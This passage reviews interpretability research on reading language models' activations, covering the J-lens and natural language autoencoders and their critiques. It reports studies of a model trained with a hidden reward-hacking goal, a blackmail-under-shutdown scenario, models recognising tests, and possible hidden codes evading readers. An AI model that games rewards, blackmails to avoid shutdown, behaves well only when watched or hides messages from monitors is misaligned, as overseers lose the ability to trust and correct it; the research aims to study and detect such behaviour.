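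Lindsey and colleagues came closest to this problem when they studied a model with a hidden goal. Samuel Marks and others had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey's team found a feature for the flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 cases when they removed the conversation format from the same text. When they suppressed this feature and others related to the flaws, the probability that the model would begin an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

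This suggests that people can find a broad goal in a network's activations, not just a single planned word. But the researchers already knew the goal, and they had trained the transcoder on data that included descriptions of the flaws. The features also didn't fully explain what the model did. Another of its flaws was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so it answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best soup ingredient. Features unrelated to the goal contributed most to that answer, probably because training had rewarded the model directly for adding chocolate to recipes.

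Long tasks would also take much more work to interpret. An attribution graph explains one output token. If each graph took one or two hours to interpret, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take one person about two and a half to five years of full-time work, even if every graph made sense. Most of those tokens wouldn't need a graph, but someone would have to know which ones did. Anthropic expects that reading the long reasoning of current models will require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

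A language model working on a long task may not hold its whole plan in vectors at any one time. It can write part of the plan down, read it back later and revise it, which the Sokoban network can't do. To read the plan, a person would have to combine what the model wrote with what it computed internally. None of these studies tested whether people can do this, or whether they could read the plan of a model trained to hide it from interpretability tools. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing suspicious would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

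## Are the concepts a language model reasons with close to words?

Researchers could tell from the board what a chess or Sokoban network's plan might contain. For a language model, the vocabulary of tokens it can write provides a similar list of possible concepts. If the concepts it computes with correspond to those tokens, a person could read words directly from its activations without training a probe for each concept or labelling millions of features.

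In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that this works for a small part of each activation, and that this part matters most when the model has to reason through a step it doesn't write down. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for verbalizable representations, which are those the model can put into words if asked.

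### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to get words from an activation is the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to find hidden numbers at the dots. It takes a vector h from any layer and applies the model's usual final step, which rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, to score every token:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens works best in late layers. Earlier layers encode information differently, so the final step can decode it incorrectly.

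*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens at first returned words that could continue almost any sentence, such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers would do to the vector. Suppose someone slightly increases one number in an activation. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vectors, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. For every number in the earlier vector, it gives the rate at which each number in the later vector changes. If h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, the lens uses the matrix

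J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Gurnee and colleagues took this average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 ordinary text samples of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they apply the matrix and then the model's usual final step:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging separates what a direction stands for from how the model uses it in a particular sample. Suppose a small step in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.2 in all 1,000 samples, and raises the score for "8" by 5 only in the two samples that ask about a spider's legs. Someone who looked at just those two samples would label the direction "8". Over all the samples, the average increase is 0.2 for "spider" and 0.01 for "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

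On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, well before the logit lens did, and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known hidden step, and the J-lens found that step most often on every kind. They also tried the tuned lens, an older method that trains a correction for each layer to predict the model's output, but it tends to show the answer rather than the steps leading to it. On a question that leads through Mars to "red", the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start.

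The researchers number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens returns mostly noise before about layer 38. Between about layers 38 and 92, it often returns words for what the model is working on, and after layer 92 or so it returns the token the model is about to write. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

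### Adding up words

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Because there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, one could build any activation by adding up enough of these directions. Showing that an activation is a sum of these directions therefore means little unless the sum is short. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points one can reach by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually at most 25.

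The earlier example with five directions in two dimensions shows why the limit matters. Every point on the plane is a combination of two neighbouring directions, so a limit of two would exclude nothing, while a limit of one would leave only five rays. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation.

To see how many directions an activation typically contains, the researchers kept adding them until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this usually happened at around 25 directions. Together these directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

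Those 25 directions probably represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the count is inflated because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Later tests with lists of 80 words support this. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed about six of the words the model had already read across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, the lens showed nearly the whole list once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. A reader who sees twenty animal names should therefore conclude that the model represents the concept "animals".

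### Swapping a spider for an ant

Asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. If v_s and v_a are the two directions, and c_s and c_a are the amounts of each, the new activation is

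h′ = h + (c_a − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_a)v_a

If an activation contains 0.9 of the "spider" direction and 0.1 of the "ant" direction, the swap subtracts 0.8 of the spider direction and adds 0.8 of the ant direction. Everything else in the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6".

The swap might have changed the answer directly, because the spider direction contained a little of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swaps of the hidden step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

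The test used 50 such questions, each with a replacement chosen at random from the same category. The implied answer came first 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The method also works on a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" when the model was at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the plan had also shaped the word before the rhyme. To find "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had to trace an attribution graph back from a word the model had already written. The J-lens gives a ranked list of words without using the ending, but a person still has to guess which one is the rhyme.

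### (4 + 17) × 2 + 7

The J-lens can reveal the intermediate values in a calculation with several steps. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 when given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens, 21 first ranks first at about layer 71, 42 does so about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers also replaced each value without using the lens, using average activations from other sums. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around layer 71, and replacing 42 only at around layer 79.

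They then swapped parts of the calculation in Sonnet 4.5:

| Concept | Replaced with | Answer this implies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top answer |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| "doubled" | "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top answer |
| 7 | Another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |
| 4 or 17 | Another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

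Replacing different numbers with 63 gave different answers, so the later layers were calculating with 63 and not just repeating it. But the model apparently adds 4 and 17 outside the J-space, and the lens shows only the result. The 2 never appears by itself, because the model has already combined it with the multiplication sign into "doubled". The lens would show something like "21, doubled, 42, 49", which is closer to a person's rough notes than to a full working.

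### Which part of a concept does the work?

The model may also represent "spider" in directions unrelated to the word. To compare the two kinds of direction, Gurnee and colleagues first found a direction for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Typically, only 6% to 7% of the resulting direction's variance lay in the J-space.

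They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped in another item using one part of the concept at a time, with each part scaled to the same size. For two-step questions, they built the concept's direction from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. The J-space component made up roughly 10% to 15% of the variance for these questions.

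| What the researchers swapped | New item in the model's top five when asked to name one | New answer first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder mostly works by changing the J-space in later layers. The naming result partly follows from how the lens is built, since it picks out directions by their effect on what the model writes. The two-step result is more informative, because the lens's construction doesn't guarantee that these directions also matter for reasoning about something the model never names.

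Another experiment links what a model would say to what it does. The researchers added a question to unfinished tasks asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect. They trained only these reflections, using answers that applied ethical principles to the situation. They then tested the model, without asking it to reflect, on cases in which an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to report on progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, the J-lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly", and when the researchers removed 176 of these word directions, the score rose to 0.22.

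### What the model does without these words

Other tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

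"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. So the lens could read the concept even when the model wasn't using it, as with the count in Huang and Chang's image network.

In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

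To see what the model can do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, but kept those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

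On grade-school maths problems, removing these directions hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

They call the tasks that survive "automatic", but no independent test predicts which ones will. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Yet the model did much worse on a set of trivia questions where it had to produce the answer rather than choose one. Some of those questions may need a hidden step, and perhaps producing an answer depends more on the J-space than recognising one does.

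### English in the middle layers

If models reason with word-like representations, which language are the words in? Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), but in the middle layers the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, the Chinese for "long". The lens also showed "Chinese", so the model seems to represent the concept separately from the language of the answer.

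Earlier evidence came from the logit lens. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, a family of open models, and found English versions of the next word in the middle layers when the prompt was in another language. They thought the model represents concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages, perhaps because most of its training text was English, but they did not conclude that it translates everything into English.

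The swap fits either reading, because editing "big" would work equally well whether the direction stood for the English word or the idea of bigness. Other results in the Anthropic study favour the second reading. The model translates with the help of some features from a transcoder, the kind of network Lindsey and colleagues used for attribution graphs. One of these features responds to words for water in several languages together with common French words, and promotes "eau", the French for "water". Its input looks more like a shared concept plus a sign that the text is French than like the English word "water".

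The distinction may not matter much to someone reading the model. An English speaker could follow some of its reasoning about a Chinese text. But the evidence that the model reasons in English comes from lenses that label vectors with tokens, so a shared concept that lies closest to an English token would get an English label.

### Judgements the model does not write down

Reading words from activations would be most useful to an overseer when the model's output omits something. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

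The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still usually declined, often on ethical grounds. But some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, which it did using the directions for those words.

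They also applied the lens to the model that Marks and others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they used the J-lens on a comparison model without the hidden goal, or when they used the logit lens on the model with it. Unlike the transcoder Lindsey's team used on this model, the J-lens needed no training on descriptions of the flaws. But the researchers already knew the goal when they chose which two words to count, and someone who didn't might have overlooked both.

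Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every harmful plan would show up in the J-space. If training had made some misbehaviour as routine as breaking lines, it might bypass the J-space too. Some readouts also made no sense to them, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

The main experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. Anthropic has released code for the method, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models. The collection by Dehaene and colleagues also includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. The Gemma example in *J-Space*, a smaller check, shows that the lens can find "spiders" in another company's model, but a readout can't show that the model used that concept.

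### Does the model think in words?

Part of the impression that a language model reasons in words comes from the tool. The J-lens can output only tokens, so it returns a ranked list of them for any vector, including meaningless vectors in early layers. The list alone is therefore not evidence that the model reasons in words. The swaps are better evidence, because the model would not have output "6" when "ant" replaced "spider" if it didn't use these directions.

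But many swaps fail. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues used the same swap on different questions about a concept. For example, after they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Over four categories, the answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps of number words never worked in this test. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may have been using a representation that doesn't match any token. Number swaps can work elsewhere, as with 21 and 42 in the sum.

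Many concepts also have no single token. The J-lens shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get around this, the researchers built directions for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's activations just before each word appeared in a text. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the first token of each name did not have this effect. So the model can reason with a concept that takes several tokens to write, and the single-token limit comes from the lens.

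A word in the lens may also be only a label for something the model represents elsewhere. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a Python-code probe that ignored the J-space hardly changed, though it did change for real Python code. By contrast, when the model was given a sentence in the past tense, the probe for tense responded strongly, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A model can therefore write in the correct tense without holding the word for it.

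Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space follows the vocabulary because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, models that also generate images might develop a visual part of the J-space, which this lens would miss, but nobody has shown that they do.

This evidence suggests that a language model often keeps and uses word-like labels for things it may have to name or reason about. It is much less clear that the model thinks in language. A sentence expresses how its words relate to each other, but the J-lens gives only a list of words, so for "John loves Mary" it would not show who loves whom. The edits by McCoy and colleagues show that a model's vectors can hold such relations, but the J-lens does not recover them.

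## Can internal vectors be translated into sentences that can be trusted?

Sentences could supply the relations that a list of words leaves out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time. Anyone can read an NLA's descriptions, but checking them is much harder because nobody has a correct translation of an activation to compare them with.

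### From vector to text and back

The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. The researchers replace one token's vector in its prompt with the activation. The rest of the prompt is an instruction to describe the activation in four or five short passages, which the verbalizer writes one token at a time.

The second model, the reconstructor, is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description. A learned conversion then turns its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both models to make the average error small:

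L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, rescaled to length 1, V(h) is the verbalizer's text, and R(V(h)) is the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

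The reconstructor learns from examples that pair each description with the correct vector. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through its choice of words. Training makes it more likely to write the descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it hasn't been trained on such input. To give training a better start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing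 close to the style of the summaries. Claude wrote the summaries from the texts alone, so an NLA starts out imitating guesses about a model's thinking.

### One activation through the loop

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They took the activation at the line break after "grab it", before the model wrote the second line. The verbalizer described a humorous poem about an animal and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the likely ending. It also quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt.

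The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original description into a vector r and the edited one into r′, so the difference between them should point from the rabbit plan towards a mouse plan. They added that difference to the real activation, with α setting the strength:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ (r′ − r) / ‖r′ − r‖

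When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the change worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

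The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may only have made that word more likely. In another test, the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed the reward in the description to a penalty, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, they took this as evidence that the description had captured what the model believed about the situation.

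Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, that the added vector may work like a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The activation would then affect the choice, but it could represent the task instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer just as easily as a belief. The effect was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

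### What the score rewards

Training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor find the right vector. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that lists the words an activation responds to, such as "sorry", and then states the activation's purpose, which is to make bad news sound gentler. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the vector, and nothing in the training compares the stated purpose with what the model does. If someone replaced the stated purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

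Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, tested how far reconstruction and truth can come apart. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's usual guesses, while for the other they told Claude to make every statement false. Another model then judged the descriptions against the texts:

| | Usual guesses | False statements |
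|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged accurate before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged accurate at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote about the text was wrong. This may partly be because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie. The last word matters a great deal, since an NLA trained only on the passage about it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. If texts about cooking regularly led to false statements about dogs, for example, it could learn to treat "dogs" as a sign of cooking.

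Training removes some kinds of falsehood. When Zhang and Turner added "Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's guesses, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. It took up space and gave the reconstructor no information, since it was the same for every activation. But a false statement that varies with the activation can remain because it helps the reconstructor.

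These results come from one small model, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's. Zhang and Turner report, from Anthropic's figures, that the NLA for Opus 4.6 was accurate in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of Zhang and Turner's NLA.

### Invented details

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests, the verbalizer made false claims about the text at a roughly constant rate throughout training. Most were at least on a related subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy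 to show whether any particular claim was true.

The researchers therefore advise people to read for themes, to trust repeated claims more, and to confirm anything important by another method. They concede that they measured only claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the transcript. There is no such record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them and found that, for all four models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the NLA's claims. In one example from a Qwen model, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a single NLA description included "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could learn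 from the description that the text was about someone's real name, and perhaps roughly how the name ended, but not the name itself.

The descriptions were still informative enough that another model, given only them, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing faults also rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. This is worse than the flat rate in Anthropic's tests. Perhaps the difference comes from the models or from how each team counted, but neither team found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

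In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether one released NLA's descriptions could be matched to the right activations and whether false claims in them could be detected. He used the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each description into a vector, then compared that vector with the real activation. Human readers don't have this help. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the right description with descriptions of eight other activations, and the right one produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. He then paired 35 descriptions with fluent versions in which one claim had been changed to something absent from the conversation. The original produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

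The experiment is small, and it treats the verbalizer's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain false claims. But its result is consistent with what the score measures. A description can fit its activation better than descriptions of other activations do and still give little help in deciding whether a particular sentence in it is true.

### A private code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a code that hides information in ordinary-looking text, where no human reader would notice it. In early runs that skipped Claude's summaries, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce such a code even with the summaries.

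They looked for a hidden message by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes should ruin the reconstruction if the message lay in the choice or order of words. All three lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but those changes also delete information. Denamganaï found a similar result on the released NLA, where a paraphrase by an unrelated model moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% of the distance to the vector for another activation's description.

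These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording but weaker evidence against a code in the content. In the made-up case where "dogs" means cooking, a careful paraphrase would still mention dogs and so preserve the code.

### What the translator already knows

Since the verbalizer is a full language model, it can add things that the activation doesn't contain. It may recognise the subject of a text and fill in what it knows about it, or reconstruct part of the text and reason from there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given claim. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tests of informativeness, so those tests can compare NLAs but can't show that reading activations was necessary.

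Other researchers had raised this objection to earlier methods. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to contain no information that the translator couldn't get from the input text.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed a test that is harder to pass by repeating the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. For nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both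 had only the text, so the advantage may disappear with a stronger reader.

Another test uses models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve such models without retraining them, and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions. However, the NLAs might have inferred the word from the hints in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) translated the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered most of the secret words. If both models process the same text, subtraction should remove much of what the text alone contributes, so inference from the hints is a less likely explanation.

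### Following up a lead

NLAs have been most convincing when researchers could check what they suggested against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts with five languages. They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers untranslated, and they later found such examples in the data.

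For a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. It had learned of 52 such flaws from documents describing a fictional research paper, and further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them without admitting it. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, using different sets of tools in different runs. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models, rather than just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted against 22 reports they graded by hand.

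Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They showed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

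The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the early training data, because they quickly found the fictional paper by searching for "reward model". It also did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. An auditor who relied on it would still have missed the hidden aim in more than 80% of runs.

This NLA's training did not include the fictional documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had learned them, so the phrase "reward model" could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out the model's latent knowledge. An auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned may not care where the phrase came from, but its source matters when explaining what produced a particular answer. NLAs trained at a later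 layer named particular habits but never mentioned reward models, which is some evidence that the activation mattered.

### Suspicion that the model did not write down

If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often NLA descriptions of Opus 4.6 referred to a test when the model's own text didn't. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens of the response into descriptions, and counted the transcript if any of the 50 referred to a test. They used an automatic grader to classify the descriptions, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

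Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees using the model for coding, the grader flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic gives some of the individual rates:

| Transcripts | Share in which NLA descriptions referred to a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
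| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real use of Claude.ai, from users who allowed training on their data | Under 1% |

In the first of these, the model never wrote down any such suspicion. The researchers also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. On six evaluations, the rate rose when they added a vector associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it, as they expected. On eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to look more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise.

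These checks make it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random, but they don't establish that the model believed it was being tested. As Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that represented an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way to all these changes. This matters most for SWE-bench, where some of the flagged descriptions named the benchmark, because a model might recognise the format of a task without concluding that it is being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues removed word directions like "fake" from Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes attempted blackmail, which is stronger evidence about what it believed.

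The rates are also not probabilities. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary, and sampling more would tend to raise every rate. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion of a test less often than the model's written responses did, partly because a remark about it took up only a small part of a long response. Even at tokens right next to such a remark, the descriptions didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare sets of transcripts.

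### Asking a question about an activation

Earlier translators answer questions about activations. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model on activations paired with questions whose answers they knew from the original prompt. For instance, if the prompt told an assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, they could ask what the assistant intended to discuss and know the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues called such models activation oracles and improved them by first training them to reproduce the text around an activation.

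An oracle is convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but in the language-switching case nobody would have thought to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. An oracle is also trained only on questions whose answers people already know, and the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. An NLA needs neither labelled answers nor a question.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. Asked why an assistant had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Oracles trained from an existing NLA were better than those trained from an unmodified model, but the simpler method of first training the model to reproduce nearby text often worked about as well and took less compute. They used a single, narrow set of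 questions, so better oracles are probably possible.

### Training for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model could verify against the text and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. Fifty extra rounds of this training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. They rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of activations they could fit, while the standard method rewards a single best estimate. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. Neither method checks claims about the model's reasons.

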